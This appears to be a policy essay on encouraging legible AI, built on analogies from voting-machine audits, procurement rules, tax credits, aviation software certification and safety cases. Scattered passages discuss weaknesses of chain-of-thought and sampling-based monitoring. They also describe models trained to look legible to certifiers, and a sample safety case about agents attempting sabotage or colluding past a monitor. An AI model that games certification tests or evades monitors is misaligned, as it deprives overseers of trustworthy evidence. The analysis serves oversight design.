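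Suppose 520 of 1,000 voters choose candidate A and 480 choose B, but a software fault records every twentieth vote for A as a vote for B. The machine reports 494 votes for A and 506 for B, so the wrong candidate wins. The total still matches the number of people who signed in, and a recount only rereads the same memory. An opinion poll might make officials suspicious, but it couldn't prove an error.

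Officials could run parallel tests, in which they set aside some machines on election day and cast votes with a known total on them. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, explain that this isn't enough, because finding a fault doesn't show whether it changed the result, and the only remedy may be to hold the election again. They cite a system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but could hold only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. Parallel testing would probably have missed the problem.

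### Software independence

Rivest, a computer scientist at MIT, and Wack, of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a test for voting systems called software independence. A system passes if an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The error can go unnoticed when it happens, but if it changes the result, it must leave evidence that people could find later.

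Paper usually provides that evidence. Voters can mark ballots by hand and feed them into a scanner, or choose on the screen of a ballot-marking device, which prints a ballot for them to check. A county can also add a printer to an electronic machine so that voters see a record of their choices before they leave. In the invented election, a hand count of the paper would show 520 votes for A, whatever the software had done.

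The law determines whether officials can then correct the result. If the paper counts as the official ballot, they can replace the machine's total with the paper count. Rivest and Wack call such a system strongly software-independent. If the paper serves only to reveal errors, officials may have to hold the election again.

*SOBA* (2011) points out that software independence doesn't guarantee that the paper trail is intact or practical to search. Officials still have to guard the ballots and then examine enough of them.

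### Auditing a sample of ballots

A risk-limiting audit can reduce the work of checking an election result. Officials first set a risk limit, the largest chance they will accept of letting a wrong result stand. They then draw ballots at random until the sample strongly supports the reported winner. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand.

A popular method called BRAVO works like a bet. Suppose the machines report that A beat B by 60% to 40% in an election with 100,000 ballots, and officials set a risk limit of 5%. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.2 (60% divided by 50%) for every sampled ballot for A, and by 0.8 (40% divided by 50%) for every one for B. They stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%. If the first 150 ballots split 90 to 60, the score is:

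*1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5*

The auditors can then stop, having looked at 150 of the 100,000 ballots. If A and B had really tied, each ballot would be as likely to multiply the score by 0.8 as by 1.2. The score would stay at 1 on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most one in 20. If A had lost, the chance would be even lower.

Audits of close elections need much larger samples. If the sample matches the reported result, an audit needs about 600 ballots for a 55% to 45% win and about 15,000 for a 51% to 49% win. *PROVIDENCE* (2022) presents a more efficient method, which Rhode Island's elections board used to audit its 2021 elections. Some states require a risk-limiting audit before they certify results.

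### How paper came back

*Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) recounts how American security studies in the 2000s found weaknesses in voting machines that would let someone manipulate votes on a large scale without even careful officials noticing. After one such review, California's secretary of state withdrew approval from several voting systems in August 2007, then allowed them back only under strict conditions.

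Federal standards changed much more slowly. NIST recommended against paperless machines in a 2006 draft but soon softened the wording, according to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker. A 2008 draft of the federal guidelines included software independence, and the advocacy group Free Speech For People (2021) noted that the final version did not arrive until 10 February 2021.

Russian cyberattacks during the 2016 election made the problem more urgent. Virginia decertified all its paperless machines in September 2017, two months before a statewide election. Congress gave states $380 million for election security in 2018 and another $425 million in 2020. In August 2019 a federal judge ordered Georgia to stop using its paperless machines after that year's elections. According to the Brennan Center and Verified Voting's *Costs for Replacing Voting Equipment in 2024*, Indiana, Mississippi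 and Tennessee passed laws requiring paper records by 2024, and Texas gave its counties until 2026.

Early in 2006, Herrington reported a forecast that 69 million voters would use optically scanned paper ballots and 66 million would use electronic machines, some with paper printers. No figure for 2006 is directly comparable with later ones, which include estimates from the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, and forecasts for 2024.

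| Election | Votes with a paper record | Registered voters in places with paperless machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 82% | 22% |
| 2020 | 93% | 9% |
| 2024 | About 98% (forecast) | About 1.4% (forecast) |

The columns don't have to add up to 100%, partly because people in places with paperless machines could still vote by mail on paper. Mail voting also explains some of the increase in 2020.

In February 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) put the figure at 96%, with 69% hand-marked ballots and 27% from marking devices. The lower number probably reflects a different way of counting, since no state is known to have gone back to paperless machines. Louisiana is the main holdout. KEDM's *Procurement Solicitation issued for new voting system network* (2026) reports that the state invited vendors in October 2026 to negotiate over an auditable statewide system. According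 to WBRZ's *Louisiana moves closer to choosing new voting machines* (2026), it was still choosing in December, after two failed attempts to replace its machines, some of which are about 35 years old.

The order of events suggests that money and state action mattered more than federal certification. The guidelines that the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2021) adopted are voluntary, though at least 38 states used the federal standards in some way at the time. The commission's *Certified Voting Systems* dates the first approval under the 2021 guidelines to July 2025, when nearly all votes already had a paper record. The guidelines may still prevent a return to paperless machines. But the 2002 act had distributed billions of dollars without requiring a record that voters could check, so later grants had to help replace machines the earlier money had helped states buy.

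### What voters and officials gave up

Accessibility was the hardest loss to deal with. A blind voter could use an electronic machine through headphones, but couldn't check a printed ballot without help or more software. In 2006, Saltman's *Independent Verification* reported that advocates for blind voters were calling paper printouts discriminatory and unlawful. Rivest and Wack accepted that a system might be software-independent for most voters but not for blind ones.

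Ballot-marking devices restored much of the access, since they can read out the choices and print a ballot. But the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Version 2.0* (2021) acknowledge that keeping one device per polling place just for disabled voters has worked poorly. Poll workers struggle to operate it, and if few people use it, its distinctive ballots can reveal how they voted. Having everyone use the devices would protect secrecy, but Free Speech For People (2025) argues that machine-printed ballots, which Georgia requires for all in-person voters, are not a trustworthy record of what voters intended.

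Scanners preserved most of the speed. Research has found that full hand counts are slower, costlier and more prone to error (ABC News, *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*, 2026), so most places let machines count and have people check the paper afterwards. That check can come too late, as in Michigan, which Free Speech For People found certifies results from computer totals and audits the paper months later. Paper can also cause delays, as in November 2026, when a faulty barcode on paper ballots held up voters in Westchester County, New York (O'Bier, *Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County*, 2026).

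The Brennan Center and Verified Voting estimated that replacing the last paperless machines would cost a modest sum, about $37.5 million, assuming $8,500 for a scanner and a marking device in each of 4,407 precincts. Federal grants covered much of the earlier work, but they fell to $75 million a year in 2022 and 2023. The counties that still use paperless machines tend to be rural and short of money, according to the election news outlet Votebeat (2025). A one-off grant can pay for the switch, but voting machines last only 10 to 20 years, and someone has to pay for their replacements.

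### Checkable results instead of readable code

The move to paper did not require voting software to become readable. A scanner can run complicated, proprietary code because people can check its total by counting the ballots by hand. Software independence is therefore closer to an outcome standard than a design standard.

The 2021 guidelines accept either paper or a cryptographic system, which gives each voter a coded receipt and lets the public verify the count without learning how anyone voted. This choice addressed the objection that making paper compulsory would freeze technology and block better forms of verification, an argument by opponents that the Congressional Research Service (2008) summarised. It hasn't yet produced much competition for paper, and the guidelines noted a lack of cryptographic systems on the market.

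A similar rule for AI would require that people be able to check a model's results without trusting the model. It would suit tasks with an independent check, such as writing a mathematical proof that separate software can verify. But like any outcome standard, it would give developers a reason to build legible models only where legibility was the cheapest way to pass.

A chain of thought is also weaker evidence than a paper ballot. A voter knows whom she chose and can reject a ballot that shows the wrong choice, but nobody has independent knowledge of what a model's reasoning should contain. Georgia's ballots are a closer comparison because, although they carry readable text, scanners count the votes from a QR code that voters can't read. Legislators set a deadline of July 2026 to stop counting from the codes, failed to find a replacement in time and postponed the change to 2028. Auditors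 can count the text by hand and compare the totals, but an overseer reading a chain of thought has no such simple way to confirm that it matches the computation behind the model's actions.

Random sampling also works less well for AI than for elections. An election audit checks one overall result, which a few miscounted votes rarely change, but a single action by an AI agent can do serious harm. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 150 actions has about a 1.5% chance of including a harmful one.

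Rivest and Wack's ideas about certification may be more useful to AI regulators. They thought it reasonable to ban software-dependent voting systems. If officials allowed them, the manufacturer should have to formally prove that the software was correct, while software-independent systems could be certified with less evidence. An AI regulator could likewise demand more evidence for models that are hard to monitor, so choosing a legible design would save developers more money or time on compliance. Requiring a formal proof would amount to a ban, though, because nobody can provide one for a large language model.

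### Elections cannot move abroad

States could require paper records without worrying that elections or manufacturers would move elsewhere to avoid the rule. A state has to hold its elections at home, and governments are practically the only customers for voting machines, so a manufacturer that refused to provide a paper record would lose sales. Louisiana's progress was slow because its attempts to buy machines failed, not because anyone threatened to leave.

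AI developers have private and foreign customers, and they can move some of their work. A government has power similar to election officials' only over AI it buys for its own use, such as a system for deciding benefit claims. Even then, a developer might build a legible version for the government and keep selling an opaque one to everyone else.

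## Government purchasing and tax credits for AI

A government that buys AI is one customer among many, so it has less power over developers than election officials had over the makers of voting machines. It can still reward developers of legible models through its contracts and give them tax credits for selling those models to other customers.

### How a buyer can reward a design

An agency can set a minimum requirement and reject any model that fails it. For example, it might refuse to let a model assess benefit claims unless inspectors can read its full chain of thought. This works if several companies can comply, but if none can, the agency has to drop the requirement or do without a model. Companies also gain nothing by exceeding the minimum.

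An agency can instead give legibility some of the points when it scores bids. Suppose officials mark two bids out of 100, with these invented results:

| | Performance | Price | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| Legible model | 80 | 70 | 80 |

The agency chooses a weight for legibility and splits the rest equally between performance and price, where the opaque model averages 85 and the legible one 75. If legibility counts for 10%, the opaque model wins by 79.5 to 75.5. If it counts for 20%, the legible model wins by 76 to 74. The legible model wins whenever:

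*weight of legibility > opaque model's lead elsewhere ÷ (opaque model's lead elsewhere + legible model's lead on legibility)*

If the legible model trails by 10 points on performance and leads by 50 on legibility, it wins only when legibility counts for more than 10 ÷ (10 + 50), or about 17%, of the marks. If it scored only 50 for performance, legibility would have to count for more than a third, which an agency would find hard to justify. The result also depends on how officials measure legibility. If a different panel gave the opaque model 40 for legibility and the legible one 45, the legible model, with its original performance score, would win only if legibility counted for more than two thirds of the marks.

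An agency could also pay more for a legible model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests justifying the higher price by counting a poor understanding of a system as one of its costs. Suppose an opaque model costs $10 million and a legible one $11.5 million. If the agency expects opacity to cost it $2 million in extra testing and unexplained failures, it treats the opaque bid as $12 million and buys the legible model. The $2 million estimate is also the most extra the agency would pay for legibility.

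A government can promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it meets a specification. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) cites Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its purchasing power to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. Such a promise suits legible models that nobody has built at full size, because the developer knows before training that the government will buy the model if it meets the specification.

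### What American agencies ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) encourages agencies, "where appropriate", to seek documentation that makes AI more transparent and explainable. It defines explainability as an agency's ability to give evidence or reasons for a system's output, so a post-hoc explanation would probably be enough. It also strongly encourages agencies to specify the results they want and leave the method open. Agencies are told to test products on data the vendor can't see, so an opaque model that performs well can satisfy all of this guidance.

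A second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), implements a presidential order against "woke AI" and mainly concerns truthfulness and political neutrality. Agencies must ask language model vendors for an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. They should not demand sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

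Neither memorandum rewards legible design, but a footnote in the second allows agencies to use vendors' disclosures to compare offers if they include suitable criteria when they invite bids. Some developers publish monitorability results in their system cards, so an agency could already award points for good results. An agency that did so could have given Astra a lower score based on OpenAI's own system card. No agency appears to have used such a criterion, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

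The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, came closer to a legibility requirement in June 2026 with a proposed contract clause that includes a duty to disclose intermediate steps, which might cover some of a model's reasoning. According to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, a coalition of contractors objected that its members can't compel as much disclosure as the clause would require. Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its platform, asked the GSA to withdraw the whole rule. Some companies warned that they might pursue government contracts outside the GSA.

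The contractors' objection has merit because agencies often buy models through resellers and software platforms, so a purchasing rule may bind a company that has no control over how the model works. The rule affects design only if that company can pass the requirement on to the developer or switch to a developer that complies.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) treats interpretability as a subject for research and recommends investing in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, explains that the administration was worried about using unpredictable systems in high-stakes national security work. The encyclopedia entry *AI Action Plan* describes a planned research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Such a programme could make legible models cheaper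 to build, but it doesn't commit any agency to buying them.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, wants agencies to go further and prefer more interpretable systems, especially for high-stakes uses. It concedes that nobody can yet produce the interpretability ranking this would require. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could start developing standard measures, though it calls this "potentially premature". Its memo describes interpretability mainly as research that opens up black boxes. A ranking based on that research might favour a company that employs many people to study an opaque model over a rival whose model needs less study. An agency that wants legible designs would have to score how well inspectors can understand how the product it is buying works.

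### Limits on use in France and Canada

Some governments restrict how their officials may use algorithms, which indirectly limits what those governments can buy. In 2018 French senators challenged a law that let public bodies make decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. The Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council), which reviews French laws before they take effect, upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC*, but only under strict conditions.

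A public body must tell people when an algorithm alone made a decision about them, and must describe the algorithm's main features on request. If this would reveal a protected secret, the body can't rely on the algorithm alone. Officials who hear an appeal must not rely on an algorithm alone either. The public body must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, intelligibly and in detail, how it handled their case. The Conseil concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules can't be the sole basis of a decision unless the public body controls and validates the revisions.

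The ban on self-revision might not apply to a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training, because such a model doesn't revise its own rules. The duty to explain each case in detail is a bigger obstacle, because neither the public body nor the developer can fully explain how the model reached its answer. But the conditions cover only decisions made entirely by algorithm. A public body could therefore keep an opaque model and have an official make the final decision, even if the official nearly always agreed with the model.

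The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in April 2023, also covers systems that only assist officials. Departments first assess how much a system could affect people, on a scale from one to four. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. For more consequential decisions, anyone who loses a benefit must receive an explanation of the criteria and the main factors behind the decision. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 federal institutions, although some, such as the Canada Revenue Agency, are exempt.

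Canada also asks more of vendors than the United States does. A department that uses proprietary software must obtain every released version, and the government keeps the right to test it and to bring in outside auditors for an investigation or court case. These rights would help an auditor much more with a scorecard than with a large language model. A separate explanation tool might also supply the principal factors behind a decision, as in American credit law. The Canadian rules encourage vendors to cooperate with inspectors more than they encourage them to make models that inspectors can understand.

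### How much a public buyer can change

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counted 1,743 US federal AI contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under them, or about $2.8 billion a year. The figure is rough because the researchers searched contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI", which included services as well as models. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) gives a lower estimate of $5.6 billion over three years.

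Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue alone was about $50 billion in November. Federal AI spending of $2.8 billion is less than 6% of that and is split among many contractors. A 10% premium on all federal AI spending would come to $280 million a year. In the earlier invented example, a developer needed $200 million a year just to have a smaller model reason for longer, and the largest real developers have far more users.

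Federal spending on AI could grow quickly, since the same contracts allow for up to $91.8 billion, or about $9 billion a year if spent evenly over ten years. But the Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion of that potential spending, and both OMB memoranda exempt national security systems. All other agencies together account for only $1.1 billion, so a preference for legible models would need the Defense Department's support to have much effect.

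The government currently pays less than other customers for AI. Blake (2026), in *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End*, reports a McKinsey forecast that agencies will move from $1 introductory contracts to commercial prices through 2027. OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to give agencies 27 months of discounted access (Jamison (2026), in *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). Agencies could accept smaller discounts in return for more legible models, which would benefit developers as much as an equal price premium. The OpenAI deal also replaces a flat fee with charges based on use (Robles (2026), in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). If a model writes out more reasoning, an agency that pays by the token automatically covers some of the extra cost, but it also has a reason to prefer a model that writes less.

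A developer that agrees to supply a legible model must also decide whether to change its whole product or make a special version for the government. Suppose the government accounts for 5% of the use of the hypothetical developer's opaque model, which costs $100 million to train and $400 million a year to run.

| Legible design | Extra cost in first year, whole product | Extra cost in first year, government version only |
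|---|---|---|
| Concept module | $20 million | About $105 million |
| Existing smaller model, longer reasoning | $200 million | $10 million |

The concept module adds only 4% to training and running costs, but a separate government version would mean training a second model for $104 million, so changing the whole product is cheaper. The extra cost of longer reasoning grows with use, so the developer saves $190 million by offering it only to the government. A public buyer can therefore change a whole product most easily when legibility comes from training and adds little to running costs. It will probably get a special version if legibility is expensive to run or if private customers would notice weaker performance.

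GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* describes another federal policy, which pushes agencies to buy ordinary commercial products. This leaves the government less room to order a legible model that the market doesn't offer, so a legible model has the best chance of being bought if it is already a standard product.

A leading developer may also accept the loss of federal contracts if it objects strongly enough to the government's terms. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The defence secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Denford and colleagues report effectively ended its federal work. Arbel treats the dispute as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to leading developers. A legibility requirement would probably provoke less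 resistance than those military and surveillance uses, but a company that thought its architecture gave it a large lead might also refuse.

### Tax credits for research

Tax credits can influence developers and customers who do no business with the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25% credit for investment in AI security research and responsible development. A company would qualify only if it spent more than in the previous year, published its findings (with sensitive details removed) and maintained a public policy for handling growing risks. Interpretability would count under "transparency", one of eight eligible areas. The credit would end after ten years.

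The credit would pay for research, so it might cover the labelling and experiments behind a new legible design, but almost certainly not the extra computing needed to serve customers with that design. The proposal also doesn't specify whether the credit applies to all qualifying spending or only to the increase. If it applies only to the increase over the previous year, a company that raises its research budget from $100 million to $140 million gets $10 million that year, then nothing if it keeps spending $140 million. A company that alternates between $100 million and $200 million gets $25 million every other year, while one that spends a steady $150 million gets nothing after the first year. Measuring the increase against average spending over several years would reduce this incentive to shift spending between years.

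In *Racing to Safety*, Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal-Cohen propose a broader plan that combines a credit for safety research with incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products. They would also recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety research. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, included tax penalties that grew with continued non-compliance. Recapture could discourage opaque designs as well as reward legible ones, but only if the law counted opacity as unsafe.

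The model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Arbel argues that these companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed where they spent it. He sees the same problem in AI and says that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team, then gave it only 1% to 2%. A credit may have less effect on a developer that is losing money, though, because a company can't use an ordinary credit until it owes tax. Lawmakers could pay such companies in cash instead.

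### The case for rewards over mandates

Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues for these incentives. American politicians are reluctant to impose mandates because they fear burdening domestic firms, and rewards avoid that objection. Arbel also doubts that anyone yet knows enough to write good mandates. Rewards could produce better methods, and courts or regulators might later treat the successful ones as the standard of care.

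The argument about knowledge applies well to legibility, which has no agreed measure. But a reward for legible products also needs a measure, because the tax authority has to decide which products qualify. A faulty measure would waste public money but would not force developers to adopt the wrong design, so the risk is smaller, though not trivial. Arbel also accepts that incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard. A developer with a much cheaper opaque model could decline the reward.

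His proposed usage credit is the clearest example of a tax incentive that would pay for a product. Businesses and individuals would get back, say, 10% of what they spent on certified AI services. If an uncertified service cost $1.00, a certified one could sell for $1.11 and cost the buyer about the same after the credit. Certification would cover properties such as resistance to attacks and the interpretability of a model's core reasoning. The developer would benefit for as long as people used the model, which suits legible designs that are expensive to run.

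The credit could also influence foreign developers that sell to Americans. Arbel points out that Korean appliance makers and Japanese car companies redesigned products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. The credit would be much more powerful than a federal purchasing preference, but also more expensive. If half of a developer's $50 billion in revenue came from eligible customers and all of that half qualified, the credit would cost the Treasury $2.5 billion a year for that company alone.

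### How companies could relabel spending

Companies could claim a research credit for work they would have done anyway. Arbel acknowledges that many safety tests largely track a model's general abilities, which makes it hard to separate safety research from capability research. Chain of thought poses the same problem because it also makes models more capable. If a company relabelled a planned $200 million reasoning project as transparency research, a 25% credit could bring it $50 million without making any model more legible than planned. Requiring companies to spend more than the year before wouldn't stop this, because the relabelled project would count as an increase in transparency spending.

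Arbel replies that developers already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so they would have little reason to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, especially given the damage to their reputations. He and Eyal-Cohen also propose audits. His reply covers companies that spend the subsidy on extra capability research, but a company could also relabel work it already planned as safety research. The publication rule proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation may be a better safeguard, because a company would have to show rivals any commercially valuable work it wanted to pass off as safety research. The rule's exceptions for sensitive findings would have to be narrow.

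| Proposal | What it pays for | Would it pay for a legible product? | Main way to abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's credit | Research | No | Relabel capability research |
| Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's research credit | Research | No | Relabel capability research |
| Arbel's usage credit | Use of certified services | Yes, if certification requires legibility | Train the model to pass the certification tests |
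| Federation of American Scientists' credit for adopters | Adoption of interpretable AI | Yes, if officials can define it | Add an explanation tool to an opaque model |

Paying for products makes it harder to profit from relabelled research, but it gives developers a reason to make their models merely look legible. A company could train a model to write tidy reasoning for the certifier. Certifiers could counter this with planted hints like those in OpenAI's monitorability tests. They would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, or developers would train their models to mention the hints and little else.

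## Aircraft software certification and safety cases for AI

An agency that pays for legible models first has to define legibility. A safety regulator can avoid this by requiring developers to show that a product is safe before anyone uses it. The rule doesn't have to mention legibility, because developers who understand how their product works can usually show this more easily. American guidance on model risk gave banks a mild incentive of this kind, since it made opaque models more work for them. Aviation places a much stricter burden of proof on developers, and AI developers have begun to borrow a looser approach called the safety case.

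### How DO-178C ties code to requirements

Authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada mainly use a standard called DO-178C to approve software in commercial aircraft, as *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) explains. The standard sorts software into five levels by the possible effects of a failure, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety.

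*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes the standard's traceability rules. Developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and must link the code back to a requirement. If a requirement calls for a warning when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, an inspector can find the lines of code that produce the warning, or start from any line and find the requirement it serves.

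Tests can confirm that software meets its requirements, but they can't easily show that it does nothing else. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how DO-178C's predecessor dealt with this problem, using measures that DO-178C kept. Engineers write tests from the requirements alone, run them, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Any code the tests didn't exercise may do something the requirements don't include.

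The required test coverage increases with the severity of a potential failure. At Levels A to C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Levels A and B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

### Three conditions and four tests

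Suppose an aircraft should sound a warning under this rule:

*warning = (low and gear up) or test button pressed*

The three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Low | Gear up | Button pressed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Warning |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Silence |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Silence |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Warning |

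Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the aircraft's height and have different results, so height alone can change the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the landing gear, and tests 3 and 4 show it for the button.

A weaker measure could miss a serious mistake. Tests 1 and 2 make the decision come out both ways, which is all that Level B requires. But a program that checked only the height and ignored the gear and the button would pass both tests.

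MC/DC can also expose hidden behaviour. Suppose a programmer left in a fourth condition, not covered by any requirement, that silences the warning during maintenance. All four tests pass with maintenance mode off, but none of them shows the fourth condition changing the result. The coverage is therefore incomplete, and someone has to explain why the condition is there.

A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, but 2ⁿ tests to try every combination. With 36 conditions, that means 37 tests instead of about 69 billion. Running all 69 billion would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues found decisions that large in real Level A software, but they were rare. In five pieces of aircraft equipment, about 81% of the logical expressions had only one condition.

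Even the shorter method is expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. The standard doesn't prescribe a design, but a manufacturer can save money by writing simple software. The simple expressions in the five pieces of equipment are consistent with this incentive, but the figures don't include less critical software for comparison, so they can't show that the standard was the cause.

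### Why the test says little about a neural network

A single artificial neuron can apply the same warning rule. It counts each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, then multiplies by weights and adds:

*warning if (1 × low) + (1 × gear up) + (2 × button pressed) ≥ 2*

This gives the right answer in all eight cases. But the code now contains only one condition, whether the sum reaches 2, so tests 1 and 2 achieve full MC/DC. If the weights were 2, 0 and 0, the gear and the button would have no effect on the neuron's output. The same two tests would still pass with full coverage, because MC/DC covers the conditions in the code and not the weights that determine the neuron's behaviour.

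More tests would expose this fault, because each input has a plain meaning and there are only eight combinations. Engineers cannot test a network that detects runways in camera images as thoroughly, because each image contains millions of pixel values, which have no plain meaning individually and far too many combinations to check.

Dmitriev and colleagues quote a finding that one randomly chosen input covered 100% of a network's code. The difficulty of full coverage depends on the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) explains that coverage is trivial with tanh, a smooth function, and intractable with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so gives every neuron two possible modes. Even if engineers could test every neuron in both modes, they still wouldn't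 know what each one was for.

Traceability also fails, because training sets the weights automatically and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which the standard allows. But a manufacturer would then have to verify all the behaviour the file produced, which the researchers consider impossible for a large network.

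They did find a route to certification at Level D, the second lowest. The manufacturer writes ordinary requirements for what the network should do, freezes its weights before use and tests it against those requirements. The trained network counts as a detailed design, which nobody has to check at Level D. The route is closed at Levels A to C because the detailed design must be checked at those levels.

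*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of ways to certify machine learning, which concluded that no method is sufficient by itself at every level. Manufacturers have therefore largely kept neural networks out of the most critical aircraft functions, even though DO-178C doesn't ban them.

### The neural networks of ACAS Xu

Engineers can sometimes prove things about a neural network they can't read. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers first stored its advice in a lookup table covering possible positions and speeds of two aircraft. The table took up about 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

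In 2017 a Stanford team led by Guy Katz introduced Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks across a whole range of situations, rather than testing one situation at a time. For example, the team could check that the network would never advise that the way was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated distances and speeds.

Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, too many to check one at a time. Reluplex ruled out most combinations in bulk. It proved some properties and found inputs that violated others, but some checks took hours.

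Engineers proved properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks even though the networks stayed opaque, so formal proof can partly replace legibility. But these networks were unusually easy to verify. Each had only five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed, and engineers could compare its advice with the original lookup table. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can define "helps with a cyberattack" as a range of input values.

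### Europe's route to approving machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has spent several years working out what evidence could replace traceability and code coverage. In an early project, it worked with the company Daedalean on how to gain confidence in neural networks used in aircraft. EASA later issued guidance for Level 1 AI systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with people as a team and may make some decisions automatically under human oversight.

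EASA is now turning that guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA expects to maintain aviation's current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers Level 1 and 2 AI and deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

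If regulators accept evidence about training data and test performance instead of traceability, manufacturers will be able to use neural networks in more roles, but legible designs will lose some of their advantage. Explanation tools had a similar effect in credit scoring. The remaining advantage depends on how hard it is to produce the new evidence for an opaque network.

Aviation regulators could be strict because conventional software already flew aircraft well. Large language models have no such substitute, so AI regulators who don't want to ban them need to let developers meet the burden of proof with more than one kind of evidence.

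### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that British regulators rely less on detailed technical rules. Operators would instead have to identify the main hazards on each platform and show, in a document called a safety case, that these were under control. Regulations in 1992 made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations. British nuclear plants already had something similar, but Piper Alpha made the approach widely known.

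Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate over safety cases for the most advanced AI as still young, although safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case has three parts, which an invented example can illustrate:

- **Claim:** a company can let its AI agents work on its research computers without serious damage.
- **Argument:** the agents will rarely attempt sabotage, and a monitor will catch nearly all the attempts they do make.
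- **Evidence:** thousands of trials, including some with planted sabotage, show how often agents attempt it and how often the monitor catches it.

A reviewer can challenge any part. The trials might be too easy, for instance, or the argument might overlook two agents working together.

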